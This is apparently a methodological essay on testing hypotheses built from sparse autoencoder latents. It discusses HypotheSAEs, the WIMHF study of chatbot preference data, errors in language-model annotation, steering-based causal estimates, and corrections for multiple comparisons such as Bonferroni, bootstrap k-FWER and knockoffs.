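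For small groups, one method subtracts the group's average from each activation and outcome, so that the regression compares texts only with others in the same group, and then gives rare groups more weight. The tests used artificial datasets made from bills, in which the true hypotheses were known and the relevant topics could be made rarer. In the hardest case, the method scored 0.73 for similarity to the true hypotheses, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary lasso. For differences that change direction between groups, letting each latent have a different weight in each group raised the score from 0.48 to 0.60. Telling a language model which group each text belonged to gave no consistent benefit.

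They also applied the first method to the speeches from the 109th Congress, dividing them into policy discussion and procedural talk. The method found hypotheses about economic performance and border security that the ordinary lasso had missed, but procedural talk remained prominent in both methods' lists. Across this dataset and one of mathematics lessons, experts rated the hypotheses found only by this method at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those found only by the lasso at 2.5. The evidence is thin, with two experts per dataset and five such hypotheses per method. The approach also depends on researchers knowing which groups to compare, because it can't discover a confounder nobody has specified.

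## Does the test confirm the latent, its description or the concept?

Suppose headlines that activate a "surprise" latent get more clicks than others. This is a finding about the latent, and it doesn't establish that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks, which is a claim about the description. Even if they do, adding surprise to a headline might not increase its clicks, because something that usually accompanies surprise could be the cause. To show that the concept itself is a cause, a test would have to find that adding surprise affects clicks.

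### A latent that predicts and a description that doesn't

Suppose that half of 1,000 headlines won their A/B test. A latent that responds to surprise is active on 100 of the headlines. The language model has described the latent too broadly, as "expresses a strong emotion", which fits 200 of them.

| | Fits the description | Doesn't fit | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 60 of 80 won | 15 of 20 won | 75 of 100 (75%) |
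| Latent inactive | 40 of 120 won | 385 of 780 won | 425 of 900 (47%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The latent predicts winners well, but the description doesn't predict them at all. This is because the description also covers 120 emotional headlines on which the latent is inactive, which may express grief or anger. Only a third of them won, which cancels out the advantage of surprise.

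A fidelity score can miss this. On a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive headlines, the description would have an F1 of about 0.83, close to the average that HypotheSAEs achieved. The triangle inequality that Movva and colleagues proved for HypotheSAEs doesn't help here either, because only 40% of the headlines that fit the description activate the latent, and at that precision the inequality's guaranteed minimum is below zero.

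Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic descriptions of latents tend to be too broad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that a description's score mixes the quality of the description and of the evaluation with the interpretability of the latent, so a low score doesn't show which of the three is at fault.

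HypotheSAEs avoids the problem because its final test uses only the descriptions. A later study by an overlapping team made a different choice.

### Finding out what people prefer in chatbot answers

Developers train chat models partly on preference data, which consists of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one someone preferred. They often use this data to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. A reward model can predict people's preferences well without showing the reasons for them.

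In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for the explanation by applying a method they call WIMHF to seven datasets. These include votes from LMArena, where users compare answers from two chatbots; HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness; PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people talk to chatbots about values; and pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings probably don't reflect whether an answer is right.

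They embed both responses, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. Each latent therefore represents a way two responses can differ, such as using lists instead of paragraphs. They train a separate SAE with 32 latents for each dataset, and on average four latents are active for each pair of responses.

An ordinary SAE sets negative activations to zero, so it would need one latent for "response A uses more emojis" and another for "response B uses more emojis". Movva and colleagues dropped that step, so a latent in WIMHF is positive when A has more of the concept, negative when B has more, and zero when the concept doesn't distinguish them.

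The SAE never receives the votes. Its latents show which preferences a dataset could measure. If both responses were always equally formal, for example, no one could tell from the votes whether people like formality. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model, prompted for answers with diverse values, and differ more in content.

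### A lenient filter

GPT-5 writes a description of each latent from five response pairs with very high activations. GPT-5 mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks each as +1 if response A fits the description better, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the latent's activations. Movva and colleagues try five descriptions per latent, keep the best, and discard the latent if the correlation isn't significant after correcting for the number of latents.

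With 300 pairs and 32 latents, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so the marks need to explain only about 3% of the variation in activation. Across the seven datasets, fidelity averaged 0.33 and an average of 19.6 of the 32 latents passed. These results are much better than those from the same procedure with principal components (0.13 and 4.9), but a description can still differ considerably from its latent.

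The latent is active on all 300 pairs, so the filter also can't catch a description that fits many pairs on which the latent is inactive. In the made-up table of headlines above, the description failed because it fit headlines on which the latent was inactive.

### Testing activations instead of annotations

For each latent that passes, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

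Here $y$ is 1 if people preferred response A, $z_j$ is the latent's activation, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how the latent relates to the votes among pairs with the same difference in length. In many datasets people prefer longer answers, so without the length term, latents that mostly track length would look like separate preferences. The researchers convert the results into the change in win rate between positive and negative activations, which is easier to read.

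Using activations lets the regression cover the whole dataset without a language model reading each pair for each concept. An annotator's mistakes can't distort the estimated effect. Researchers can also trace an effect back to the pairs that produce it, which made the relabelling experiment described below possible.

Readers may mistake a result about a latent for a result about its description, but the two can differ considerably. In LMArena, responses with the latent described as "no sexual or intimate roleplay/descriptions" had a win rate 14 points lower. If this is because voters want sexual content, the latent described as "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing" should have a clearly positive effect. Its effect was only +1 point, so at least one of the descriptions probably leaves out something that matters. In HH-RLHF, a similar pair of latents had consistent effects: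 +14 points for avoiding harmful advice and −14 for going along with violent or illegal requests.

Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to read pairs with a range of activations. They did test some descriptions directly. Each dataset has its own latents, so to compare datasets they had GPT-5 mini mark 10,000 pairs from each for 12 general concepts. The results therefore concern the descriptions, at least as GPT-5 mini applies them. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance raised it on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment.

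Whether a test uses activations or annotations also affects comparisons between methods. Inverse Constitutional AI asks a language model to propose principles that explain the votes. Across five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 leading candidates were significant, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Some of that gap may arise because WIMHF was scored on its activations, while Inverse Constitutional AI was scored on noisier annotations.

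### What the checks on WIMHF support

A simple regression on all the latents predicted the votes with an average AUC of 0.672 across the five main datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. On average, the latents achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. This is good evidence that a few latents capture much of what drives the votes, but it is no evidence about their descriptions, which the regression doesn't use.

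A check against people's own reasons does involve the descriptions. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, and WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether an explanation matched any of the descriptions of the four active latents. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four random inactive latents instead.

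The second figure shows how easily a match can occur. GPT-5 was also told to ignore direction, so "I liked the discussion of AI" would match "does not discuss AI". Inactive latents are an easy comparison because they usually concern things on which the two responses don't differ. The result shows that the descriptions are often relevant to what annotators noticed, but not that they give the right reason for the choice.

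Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 descriptions of latents that predicted votes. By the median rating, all 47 were clear enough to apply and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. They judged whether each description was clear and worth exploring, not whether it matched its latent.

### Sustainability as a predictor and as a cause

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, indifference to the environment may not explain this result.

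Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found a better explanation. The annotators seem to have rejected these answers for missing the point of the question. For example, someone who wanted ideas for an elegant outfit got advice on renting and thrift shops, and someone who wanted to build a first website was told to consider its environmental impact. The description was accurate and predicted the votes, but a relevant mention of sustainability might not have made annotators less likely to choose a response.

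WIMHF can't find this out directly, because its SAE is trained only on the responses, and an answer's relevance also depends on the prompt. Adding the prompt to the embeddings barely improved prediction on average, though on HH-RLHF, including interactions between prompt and response raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their latents affect human preferences. They add that a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal, so a developer would want to know about the sustainability result either way.

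### Changing the votes and retraining

The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, which had a win rate 31 points lower. In the pairs with the highest activations, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the latter.

To test whether these votes affect a model, Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 pairs with the largest activations of the refusal latent and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and tested it on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. On its safety questions, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 votes swapped. The paper reports this gain of about 37 percentage points as "+37%". Scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's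 margin of error.

This experiment intervenes on the training data rather than on activations. It confirms that the latent picks out pairs whose labels strongly influence how a reward model judges safety. This is a causal result about the reward model, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did.

The experiment doesn't test the description either, because the researchers chose the pairs by activation. The result would have been the same if the latent had been labelled "pairs 1 to 1,000". The comparison was with unaltered data, so it doesn't show whether a language model asked to find refusals of toxic requests would have picked equally useful pairs. Swapping a vote removes a bad example but also adds a new one in favour of refusing. The researchers also didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot.

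### When similar models describe and annotate

In WIMHF, GPT-5 wrote the descriptions and GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same family, scored them. GPT-5 also judged whether the descriptions matched the annotators' explanations. HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in much the same way. If the two models share a misunderstanding, the scores won't reveal the resulting mistakes in the descriptions.

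Suppose GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both tend to call long-winded answers "cautious". GPT-5 describes a latent for long-windedness as "cautious", GPT-5 mini marks the long-winded answers as cautious, and the marks agree with the activations. The description then gets a high fidelity score and may even predict votes on held-out data. A person who used "cautious" in its ordinary sense would mark different answers and might find no relationship with the votes. The pattern is real, because the activations and votes didn't come from the language models, but its description is wrong.

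Language models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models from another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement must be due to questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but shared errors affect a test in the same way whatever their cause.

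Using an annotator from a different company than the description writer may do little to prevent shared errors. In the set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about two percentage points. Higher accuracy raised it more, by about five points for each standard deviation in either model's accuracy. The most accurate models, which researchers would most like to use as annotators, are therefore the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. A description writer and its annotator are in roughly that position, although the study did not involve concept annotation.

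Even without a shared error, annotation mistakes can change a conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Compared with the results from human labels, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for half. Most of the errors were real effects that the models missed, which fits the earlier experiment where randomly flipping marks made significant hypotheses disappear. False positives were also common. A researcher could have produced one for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt.

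These models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. However, the best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the true result lay to the significance threshold, rather than how accurate the model was. Small effects like those in the headline data are often close to that threshold.

The most direct remedy is to have people label some of the held-out texts. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, whereas adding uncorrected language model labels raised them to 30–40%. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the model's labels also controlled false positives, but they could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A hundred labels are too few to detect a small effect, so for a list of 20 hypotheses their best use may be to check whether people and the annotating model apply the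 descriptions in the same way.

### Writing new texts

Even with perfect annotation, a concept in existing texts appears alongside whatever else writers tended to include with it. Researchers can try to control for these other features. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) proposes using SAE latents as the controls, since only a few are active for any text. This works only if the latents capture everything that matters and if similar texts exist with and without the concept.

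A stronger test is to write new texts that differ only in the concept and show them to randomly chosen readers. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to do this with an SAE. The researchers start from labelled texts, such as public comments at Californian council meetings scored for civility, and use a sparse probe to find latents that separate civil comments from uncivil ones. A researcher picks the latents that look worth testing. A language model then writes replies to the comments while being steered along one latent's direction, at 25 strengths from zero upwards. Another language model rates the replies for coherence, and the researchers discard the unusable ones. With three datasets and three models, this produced 607,500 texts.

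One of their examples shows why steering isn't enough by itself. A resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the model replies as a council member while the researchers turn up a latent for insults. Without steering, the reply is warm and supports the ban. At moderate strength, it is still polite but argues that a ban would hurt businesses. At high strength, it insults the resident. Steering has changed the reply's position as well as its tone, so if readers disliked the last reply, either change could be the cause. Randomly assigning readers makes the groups comparable but doesn't solve this problem, because the replies they read still differ in both position and tone.

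The usual solution is to control for everything else in the text by including its embedding $X$ in the analysis. But the embedding also reflects the insults. Let $T$ be 1 for texts with a high measured intensity of the latent and 0 for texts with a low one. A good embedding predicts $T$ almost perfectly, so nearly all texts with the same $X$ have the same $T$, and there is almost nothing to compare. A poorer embedding would avoid this problem but miss some of the other differences between texts.

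Feldman and colleagues therefore take the treatment out of the embedding first. They predict each number in the embedding from $T$, subtract the prediction, and use the remainder $\tilde{X}$ as the control. A simpler version drops the first principal component of the embeddings, which holds most of the information about $T$ when a latent responds well to steering. They prove that the remaining bias is limited:

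$$|\tau(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{\tau}(\tilde{x})| \le 2L\delta$$

The left side is the gap between the true and estimated effects for texts with controls $\tilde{x}$. On the right, $\delta$ is how much the rest of the text still differs between high-intensity and low-intensity texts with the same controls, and $L$ is how strongly the outcome responds to such differences. (The proof gives $L\delta$, half the stated limit.) If steering changed only the insults, $\delta$ would be zero. Researchers can't measure $\delta$ or $L$ in practice, so they can use the formula to identify what causes the bias but not to calculate how large it is.

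In simulations with a true average effect of 5, controlling for the full embedding gave an average error of about 4. Subtracting the predictions reduced the error to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the language model, and dropping the first component reduced it to about 1.1, which is still more than a fifth of the effect. The main analysis left out latents that respond poorly to steering, and on these the subtraction method's average error was 379 for one of the three models.

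The simulations also favored the method, because they had no readers and the researchers calculated the outcomes from $\tilde{X}$ itself. Subtracting what $T$ predicts gives the two groups of texts roughly the same average on every number in $\tilde{X}$, so the simulated outcomes contained little of the confounding seen in the leaf-blower replies. With real readers, the subtraction could bias the estimate. If insulting replies nearly always oppose the ban, it removes the opposition from the controls along with the insults, and the estimated effect of the insults then includes the effect of the opposition. The simulations show that the correction solves the problem of having nothing to compare, but they hardly test whether it separates tone from position.

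Another difficulty is that Feldman and colleagues measure the treatment as the average similarity between the model's activations and the latent's direction, and take the name "insults" from a public database of descriptions. Even with real readers, the experiment would estimate the effect of the latent. Before calling it the effect of insults, researchers would need people to read the replies and mark which ones are insulting.

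## How can thousands of candidates be tested without false discoveries?

If a researcher tests 10,000 latents against an outcome unrelated to any of them, about 500 will look significant at the usual 5% level. Most discoveries can still be false when some of the effects are real. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, imagines a trial whose treatment changes how often people mention 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if all 100 pass the test, about 495 of the other 9,900 will pass too, so 83% of the 595 discoveries will be false.

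In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated that running many tests without correcting for their number can produce false discoveries. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis without this correction found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05.

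Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and that result would survive the correction because even random weights pass on some information about which words a sentence contains. Researchers can catch this problem by running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and comparing the results. The methods below address only false discoveries that arise by chance.

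### Three error rates

Let $R$ be the number of latents that pass a test and $V$ the number of those that have no real effect. Statisticians use three main measures of how often a procedure goes wrong:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad k\text{-FWER} = P(V \ge k), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the chance of making any false discovery. The k-family-wise error rate (k-FWER) is the chance of making $k$ or more, so controlling it for $k=5$ allows up to four. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. It is an average over repetitions of the study, so a procedure with an FDR of 10% can still produce a list in which 30% of the discoveries are false in a single study.

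The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, compares it with two alternatives on the p-values 0.004, 0.020 and 0.122. Under Bonferroni, each must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so only the first passes. The Holm correction also controls the FWER, but its threshold is 0.05/3 for the smallest p-value, 0.05/2 for the next and 0.05 for the last, stopping at the first failure, so two pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. The largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/3 passes, along with all smaller ones. Two pass here as well, but the procedures can differ a lot with more tests. In a simulation with 50 tests, half of which had real effects, 8 passed under Bonferroni, 11 under Holm and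 22 under Benjamini–Hochberg.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as tests of similar latents usually are. In a randomized trial, researchers can find a better threshold by simulation. They randomly reassign the treatment labels a thousand times, so that any apparent effect is due to chance, and record the smallest p-value from each reassignment. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below. For 100 strongly correlated outcomes, EGAP got a threshold of 0.002 this way, four times Bonferroni's 0.0005.

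### Why the data that suggested a candidate can't test it

Correcting for 20 tests isn't enough if the same data was used to pick those 20 from thousands. If a researcher picks the 20 of the 10,000 useless latents that are most strongly related to the outcome and tests them on the same data, usually all 20 will pass. This is because about 25 of the 10,000 will have p-values below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 by luck. On new data that luck doesn't carry over, and the chance that even one of the 20 passes is about 5%.

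Testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it is a harder mistake to spot with clusters. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) generated 100 random points with no groups among them and used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters. The cluster averages differed substantially because the algorithm groups neighbouring points. An ordinary test assumes the groups were fixed beforehand, so it produced far too many small p-values across 2,000 such datasets.

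Splitting the sample does not prevent false discoveries when the groups being compared come from clustering. Gao and colleagues clustered one part of the data, assigned each remaining point to a cluster according to its nearest neighbours, and tested only the newly assigned points. The p-values were still far too small. Similarly, if an algorithm divides people into tall and short, and a researcher then divides new people at the same height, the new tall group will be taller than the new short group because the heights being compared were also used to assign the groups.

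Their solution is to change what the observed difference is compared with:

$$p = P\left(\lVert \bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2 \rVert \ge \lVert \bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2 \rVert \;\middle|\; \text{the algorithm returns clusters 1 and 2}\right)$$

The right-hand side of the inequality is the distance between the two cluster averages in the real data. The p-value is the chance of a distance at least that large, counting only datasets in which the algorithm would have found these same two clusters. To compute it, they slide the clusters towards each other and apart on paper and work out at which distances the algorithm still returns them. In one example, the averages were 4 units apart and the clusters survived down to 2.8. The test then considers how often chance alone gives a distance of at least 4 among distances of at least 2.8, which is far more often than among all distances. (The actual calculation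 also holds some other details of the data fixed to make it tractable, at some cost in power.)

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extended the idea to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extended it to differences in one measurement at a time. All of these methods assume that the data are normally distributed, and the first version also assumes that every measurement is independent and equally variable. Embeddings are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

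Many interpretability studies don't need the correction. A researcher can cluster headlines by their embeddings and then compare the clusters' click rates without it, because clicks weren't used to form the clusters. The correction is needed when a researcher clusters activations and then reports that the clusters differ significantly in those same activations.

### Split the sample or test everything?

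A researcher with one dataset and thousands of latents has two sound options. One is to choose a few candidates on part of the data and test them on the rest, as HypotheSAEs does with its held-out headlines. The other is to test every latent on all the data with a much stricter threshold, using an autoencoder trained on other texts.

The two differ less than the thresholds suggest. In an example trial, 1,000 participants, half of them treated, each write an answer to an open question. For a concept that appears in about half the answers, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The table gives the observed difference a latent needs to pass under the Bonferroni correction.

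| What the researcher tests | Answers used in the test | p-value needed | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, named in advance | 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.2 points |
| 20 latents, named in advance | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 9.6 points |
| 20 latents, chosen on the other half | 500 | 0.0025 | 13.5 points |
| All 10,000 latents | 1,000 | 0.000005 | 14.4 points |

Going from 20 tests to 10,000 makes the p-value threshold 500 times stricter, but it raises the difference needed to pass by only about 50%, because chance differences become rapidly rarer as they get larger. Giving up half the data raises the needed difference by 41%.

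The table also leaves out a difference in statistical power. Testing every latent has more power than splitting, at least when the researcher ranks latents one by one and splits the data in half. After a split, the researcher tests a latent on the second half only if it ranks in the top 20 on the first. Some of the nearly 10,000 useless latents will rank high by chance, so reaching the top 20 takes a difference of about 14 points in the first half. If a latent has a true effect of 16 points, testing every latent will find it 69% of the time, and splitting will find it 49% of the time. For an effect of 20 points the figures are 96% and 85%, and for 12 points they are 22% and 13%.

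There are still good reasons to split the data. The researcher can train an autoencoder on the data at hand, which may suit unusual texts better, and can use the outcome freely to choose among its latents. More importantly, the final test can use the latents' descriptions, because it is feasible to have a language model mark the answers for 20 descriptions but not for 10,000. In practice, a researcher who tests every latent is testing activations, which the descriptions may not match.

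Some studies need to split their data into more than two parts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its data to train sparse autoencoders, 20% to match latents to concepts, and 20% to test the matches by ablation. A matching procedure can be very good at rejecting noise and still assign the wrong concepts to the latents it keeps. In this study, the matching step rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless latents it was given, but ablation supported only 45% of the matches it accepted, compared with 0.5% for control latents.

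### Testing every latent in a small experiment

Carlson, an economist at Harvard, built a framework on the second option. It is for experiments and surveys in which a few hundred people answer in their own words, which gives too few answers to train an autoencoder. Researchers usually code such answers by hand for a list of themes, which gives them many chances to find what they expect.

In the first step, a language model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder processes each answer. The answer gets a 1 for every latent that is active on at least one token, however strongly, and a 0 for all the others. The researcher then drops latents that are never active in the dataset. Carlson advises against any further selection because it would give researchers another choice to make and could discard latents with real effects.

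The second step is to state a hypothesis for each latent, normally that the treatment doesn't change how often the latent is active. A simple comparison of two groups or a regression with control variables can test this hypothesis.

The third step tests all the hypotheses together while controlling the k-FWER. It needs to know how large the differences would be by chance, given that the latents are correlated in some unknown way. It gets this from a bootstrap:

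$$S^B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \,(X_i - \bar{X})$$

Here $X_i$ holds person $i$'s contribution to every latent's estimated effect, $\bar{X}$ is the average contribution, and $\xi_i$ is a random number from a normal distribution. Subtracting the average removes any real effects. Each person gets a single random number for all the latents, so latents that tend to occur together stay correlated. The researcher repeats the draw many times, notes the $k$-th largest value in each, and sets the threshold at the level this value exceeds in only 5% of draws. The $k$-th largest value exceeds the threshold only when at least $k$ latents do, so this keeps the k-FWER, the chance of $k$ or more false discoveries, at about 5%. If at least $k$ latents pass, the researcher recalculates the threshold for the rest and tests them again.

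Carlson proves that this works even with far more latents than people, provided that $k$ is small. The proof applies as the number of people, $n$, grows without limit. Among other conditions, it requires $\log^5(pn)/n$ to shrink to zero, where $p$ is the number of latents. In the applications below, that expression is around 1,000 or higher, so the theorem provides little direct support for using the method on samples of this size, although conditions like this are often much stricter than necessary.

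Carlson therefore recommends a placebo test, in which the researcher randomly assigns people to fake treatment groups and checks how many latents pass. In one of the applications, the procedure's guarantee held on fake treatments until $k$ was above 1,700, which is better evidence for the guarantee than the theorem is.

In the fourth step, a language model describes each latent that passed, using the ten answers on which the latent was most active. A second model then reads answers not used in the earlier steps and judges whether each fits the description. The detection score, reported with a confidence interval, is the share of these answers on which the judgement matches whether the latent is active. Since the answers come from the same experiment, the score measures how well the description works there, rather than on the internet text that most published descriptions are based on.

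Carlson calls a latent well-interpreted if its description has an accuracy above 0.75. This threshold is easy to pass for rare concepts. If a latent is active in 10% of answers, a description that fits no answers at all has an accuracy of 0.90. The framework also defines precision and recall, which would expose such a description, but the applications report accuracy.

### What the framework found in three economics papers

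Carlson reanalysed four experiments from three published papers, holding back 10% to 20% of the data each time to score descriptions. The table shows how many latents passed at the 5% level when the procedure allowed no false discoveries ($k=1$) and when it allowed up to four ($k=5$).

| Experiment | People | Latents tested | Passed, k = 1 | Passed, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
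| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Explaining someone's opposition to defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing an email with access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, by Andre and colleagues, some Americans read that inflation came from pent-up demand after the pandemic. When asked to explain inflation the next day, they were 37.8 percentage points more likely than the control group to mention pent-up demand, according to the original hand coding. The framework found this effect without anyone specifying it in advance. A latent described as words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly the same amount.

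The hand coding had also found 7.9 points fewer mentions of an energy crisis. No latent specifically about energy declined, but several about the war in Ukraine and international actors did. Carlson suggests that the treatment shifted people's attention from global causes to domestic ones. If that is right, it is a more informative account than the original. The framework also detected effects that the hand coding had no category for, including more talk of greed and of Joe Biden taking office.

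A plain Bonferroni correction would have found 97 latents in this experiment. The bootstrap raised that to 106, and allowing up to four false discoveries raised it to 162. Most of the gain therefore came from tolerating a few false discoveries rather than from the bootstrap. That was worthwhile here, because four of them would be only 2.5% of the list.

The trade-off is worse in the two middle rows. For the news articles, none of the three latents that passed the strict test was well-interpreted, and one activated on the word "a" or "an" before "result". The other 14 passed only the looser test. They include supply and demand, which the original study had found, and labour shortages, which it had not. Up to four of the 17 could be false even if the procedure worked as intended, and the output doesn't identify which.

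In the police experiment, by Bursztyn and colleagues, participants read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, then explained why they thought the person had joined. The tweet implied that the person had joined either before or after reading an article with evidence for the campaign. All five latents that passed the strict test concerned the article. They included references to the *Washington Post* as a source, which rose by 14.8 points. These results mostly confirm what Bursztyn and colleagues had learned by counting phrases.

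The looser standard added latents for academic credentials (up nearly 10 points) and for being persuaded by arguments (up just over 7). Carlson points out that Bursztyn and colleagues needed additional experiments to learn about credibility and persuasion. The implied comparison goes a little far, because the latents show that participants mentioned credentials more often, while an experiment that varies the source's credibility can show whether credibility matters. Still, the result would have been very useful for choosing which experiment to run next.

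Noy and Zhang's experiment had shown that access to ChatGPT cut writing time by 40% and raised quality grades by 18%, but not how the writing changed. The framework found more reassuring and collaborative language, fewer exclamation marks, and many more emails beginning "I hope this email finds you well". Three latents responded to that phrase, so the 128 discoveries represent fewer than 128 distinct findings. The effects are easy to believe, even with a sample of only 138 people.

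Each application of the analysis took about an hour on a single rented GPU, and the calls to the describing model cost a few cents. A sceptical reader could rerun it with another autoencoder in an afternoon.

### Knockoffs

Another way to control false discoveries is to give every latent a fake copy, called a knockoff, and check whether the real latent does better. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies this method to latents that might help classify film reviews as positive or negative.

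The fake twins, or knockoffs, are random numbers with two properties. They have the same correlations with one another, and with the other latents, as the originals do, and they carry no information about the labels beyond what the real latents provide. Enkhbayar fits one regression to the originals and the knockoffs together and computes, for each latent $j$,

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

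where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its knockoff. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many useless latents are hiding among the large positive ones. To control the FDR at $q$, the method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

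$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and keeps the latents with $W_j \ge t$. With $q$ at 0.1, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 latents. This means that at most 11 latents lost to their knockoffs by as much as the threshold.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the originals. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced *Model-X* knockoffs, the version used here, which require the researcher to know how the variables are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated the latents with a normal distribution, but a latent is never negative and is often exactly zero. The knockoffs are therefore not a close match, and the true error rate could differ from 10%.

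The autoencoder also had 32,768 latents, and the method needed more texts than latents to estimate the correlations. Enkhbayar therefore kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, under 2% of the total. This filter could easily have removed a latent that activates strongly on a rare but informative phrase.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. But failing the test doesn't show that a latent is noise or spurious. A latent can fail because the dataset is too small to reveal its effect, or because another latent already supplies the same information. A latent unrelated to sentiment may also be a good latent for some other concept. Carlson avoids knockoffs because of their assumptions about the data, and that seems the safer choice for latents until someone builds better knockoffs.

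### Choices that no formula corrects

All these corrections depend on how many tests the researcher ran. EGAP distinguishes multiple comparisons, which a formula can correct for, from fishing, where an analyst runs many tests and reports only the interesting ones. Readers then don't know how many tests to correct for. A researcher who tries five autoencoders with five prompts each has run 25 analyses. A Bonferroni correction for only the 20 hypotheses in the best analysis doesn't account for the other 24 analyses.

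This can happen without any intent to deceive. A researcher might improve the prompt because the first one gives odd descriptions, and try a larger autoencoder because the first seems too coarse. Each change is reasonable, but if the researcher uses the held-out results to decide when to stop, the held-out data are serving as training data and no longer provide an independent test.

In the annotation experiment described earlier, Baumann and colleagues found that choosing among models and prompts could produce a false positive for nearly every hypothesis with no true effect. Choosing among only the seven best models, a restriction that a reviewer would probably accept as good practice, could still do so for about 70% of these hypotheses. Choosing among all the combinations could also hide 98% of the real effects and reverse the direction of 68%.

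Preregistration helps prevent false discoveries. Before seeing the results, the researchers publish which autoencoder and layer they will use, which model will write the descriptions and which will mark the texts, the exact prompts, how they will split the data, and the error rate they will control. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering several configurations and reporting all the results, so that readers can see whether a finding depends on a particular one.

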